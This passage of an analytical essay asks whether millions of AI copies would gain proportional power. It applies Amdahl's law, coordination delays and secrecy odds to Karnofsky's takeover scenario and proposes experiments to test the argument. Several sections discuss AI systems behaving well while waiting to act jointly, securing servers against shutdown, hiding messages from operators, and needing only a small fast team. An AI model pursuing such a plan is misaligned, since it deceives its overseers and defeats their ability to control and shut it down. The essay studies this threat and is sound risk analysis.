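If the million instances work separately, they do a million times the work of one instance, but each survey takes as long as it would take one instance. If they work in teams of 30, they finish each survey as fast as this method allows, but together they do only about 210,000 times the work of one instance. Adding another million instances would double the number of surveys completed in a given time without making any of them faster.

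Better scheduling could recover some of the lost output. During the 10 hours of planning and merging, 29 of a team's 30 members are idle. If they spent this time on other surveys, each survey would use 187 instance-hours, including 87 for updates. The million instances would then do the work of about 535,000. In practice they would do less, because they would have to read up on the new survey each time they switched.

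The survey's parameters are invented, so the figure of 210,000 is only an illustration. But for any positive σ and κ, a single job has a maximum speed, however many instances exist. Real groups of communicating agents have been far smaller than a million. METR reported on a group of about 1,200 in August 2026, and OpenAI used about 10,000 for its Navier–Stokes proof.

### Many separate jobs and one joint plan

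The effect of adding copies is closest to proportional when each copy can work independently. One of Shulman's examples is a government with one copy to watch every other resident. Each copy follows one person and applies fixed rules, so twice as many copies can watch twice as many people. In routine administration and surveillance, a million copies may therefore have close to a million times the effect of one. This could help a group keep power once it has gained it.

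Earning money, which Karnofsky expects to pay for further growth, is partly like this. Copies can take on separate jobs for separate customers, but the more copies there are, the more they compete for customers. In financial markets, copies would use up a shared resource, because those with the same information would tend to find the same trades, and each purchase would raise the price for the next buyer.

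Research is harder to classify. Patel claims in an essay that population size has been the main factor in how quickly societies produce new ideas. PhilGoetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, takes almost the opposite view. He counted significant advances in several lists and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blames the scientific community's inability to absorb most of what it produces. Another commenter replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. The counts alone can't show which explanation is right, and such lists may omit recent work whose importance is not yet clear.

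Extra copies add the least power when they work on a single joint plan that has to adapt to events. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. They also need property where they can run safely, because people could otherwise shut down the places where most of the servers are. If people discover one of these properties early, every part of the plan that relied on it has to change, and copies that haven't heard the news may continue with the old plan.

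If a million copies pass news through a tree like the one for the survey, an update takes about 40 steps. At 6 minutes a step, that is four hours, not counting the time needed to decide what to do. *Superintelligence 5* describes a similar delay in human organisations. An employee of a large shop can try to stop a thief as quickly as anyone else, but the organisation adds no new thinking in that moment, though it may have spent months working out the procedure beforehand.

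More copies can also make a secret harder to keep. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the plan. With 1,000 copies, the plan has a 90% chance of staying secret. With 100,000, the chance is about 0.005%. Karnofsky expects some early incidents but thinks people might not react strongly enough to them, as has happened before revolutions. If so, one mistake wouldn't end the plan, and a large group would be at less of a disadvantage than this calculation suggests.

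### Human institutions under the same laws

A defender of the argument can reply that human institutions also have indivisible work, queues and meetings, so the AI systems would only need to coordinate better than the people opposing them.

For joint plans, this makes coordination costs matter more than the number of workers. Suppose two groups work on jobs with a serial fraction of 0.1, one with 100 workers and the other with 1,000. By Amdahl's law, the larger group is only 8% faster. Halving its serial fraction to 0.05 would make it 2.1 times as fast as the smaller group.

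It is unclear whether AI copies or the people opposing them would lose less output to contention and coordination. Copies read quickly, can start with the same context and don't need to be persuaded to share a goal. But they also share blind spots, and a group working against its operators would have to hide its messages. People can coordinate openly, and Hanson points out that property rights, contracts and trade let them do so even when their values differ. They can also use AI systems, unless all those systems have joined the other side.

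The skill of individual members also isn't enough to predict how well a group will perform. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* cites a 2010 study in which groups solved puzzles, negotiated and played checkers. A group's performance across these tasks depended more on its members' ability to coordinate than on their average or highest intelligence. If the same is true of AI systems, a model that matches a good human worker could still form much better or much worse teams than human teams.

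### Faster instances and redesigned tasks

Amodei predicts that each instance will work at superhuman speed, which would avoid many of these limits. If instances did everything ten times as fast, including their exchanges with each other, a team of 30 would finish the survey in 1.6 hours, and the update to a million copies would take 24 minutes instead of four hours. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do any task at least as well as a comparable collective, since it doesn't have to divide the work.

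This is a strong reply, but it shifts the argument from the number of instances to their speed. Faster instances still have to wait for the outside world. If half of a plan's critical path is spent building things, moving them, or waiting for people to decide, even infinitely fast instances would only double the pace.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Richard Ngo argues that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. But he thinks a group has an advantage over a single mind, because it can change how it coordinates more easily than a mind can change its own structure.

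Such a change can achieve a lot, as when Carlini's redesigned compiler test freed 16 agents that were stuck on the same bug. A capable group of agents might find such improvements itself, so today's σ and κ may not be permanent.

A large group could also prepare for different ways events might unfold. Suppose a plan has ten points at which events could turn out in any of four ways. There are then about a million possible sequences, and a million instances could each prepare for one of them. The group would need much less discussion while carrying out the plan, since each member could look up the right response. But an eleventh point would require four million instances, and a twelfth 16 million. The method also works only for events that someone has foreseen, and the prepared responses have to be compatible with each other.

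### When a small advantage is enough

The strongest reply is that the AI systems may not need anywhere near a million times the power of one. If they can revise a plan in a day while their opponents take a week, a speedup of about six, the survey's figure for 30 instances, could be decisive.

If so, the hundreds of millions of further copies would do little to speed up the plan, though they could still help with separate jobs that support it, such as earning money. A danger that needs only a small, fast team doesn't depend on the AI population rivalling humanity's, so it could arise with far fewer copies than Karnofsky describes. Any company or government with the same models could also have a team just as fast.

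It is also uncertain how much power a given advantage in output would bring. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The same doubt applies to gains in output. A group may write ten times as many plans as its opponents and be unable to carry out any of them. A small lead could also be worth more than a large one if it comes at the right moment.

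### Evidence that would decide it

Researchers could test the second premise by giving the same joint task to groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instances of one model. Partway through, they would change something that made part of each group's plan useless. They could then measure how long each group took to recover and to finish. Kim, Zarov and their colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents, and the much larger projects did not include a run by one agent alone for comparison.

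If the group of 1,000 finished several hundred times as fast as one instance, adding instances would help far more than it does in the survey. If speed peaked at a few dozen instances, as in the survey, the premise that more copies mean proportionally more power would be false for joint plans of that kind, though it could still be true of separate jobs. Even a good result with 1,000 instances would be weak evidence about how a million would perform.

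The third premise needs a different test because power depends on the opponent. Groups of copies, varying in size, could compete in a simulated crisis against each other, teams of people, and mixed teams. The results would show how many extra copies would make up for slower coordination, and whether that number keeps rising as the groups grow.

Progress inside AI companies provides some indirect evidence. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from 2026, estimates that AI tools made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and later about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a small gain for companies that can run far more instances than they have engineers. But current models still need people for many steps, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the models' lack of ability and how much from the limits of parallel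 work. If instances could do every step without help, and thousands of them still made the work only a few times as fast, the cause would have to be the critical path, shared resources or coordination.
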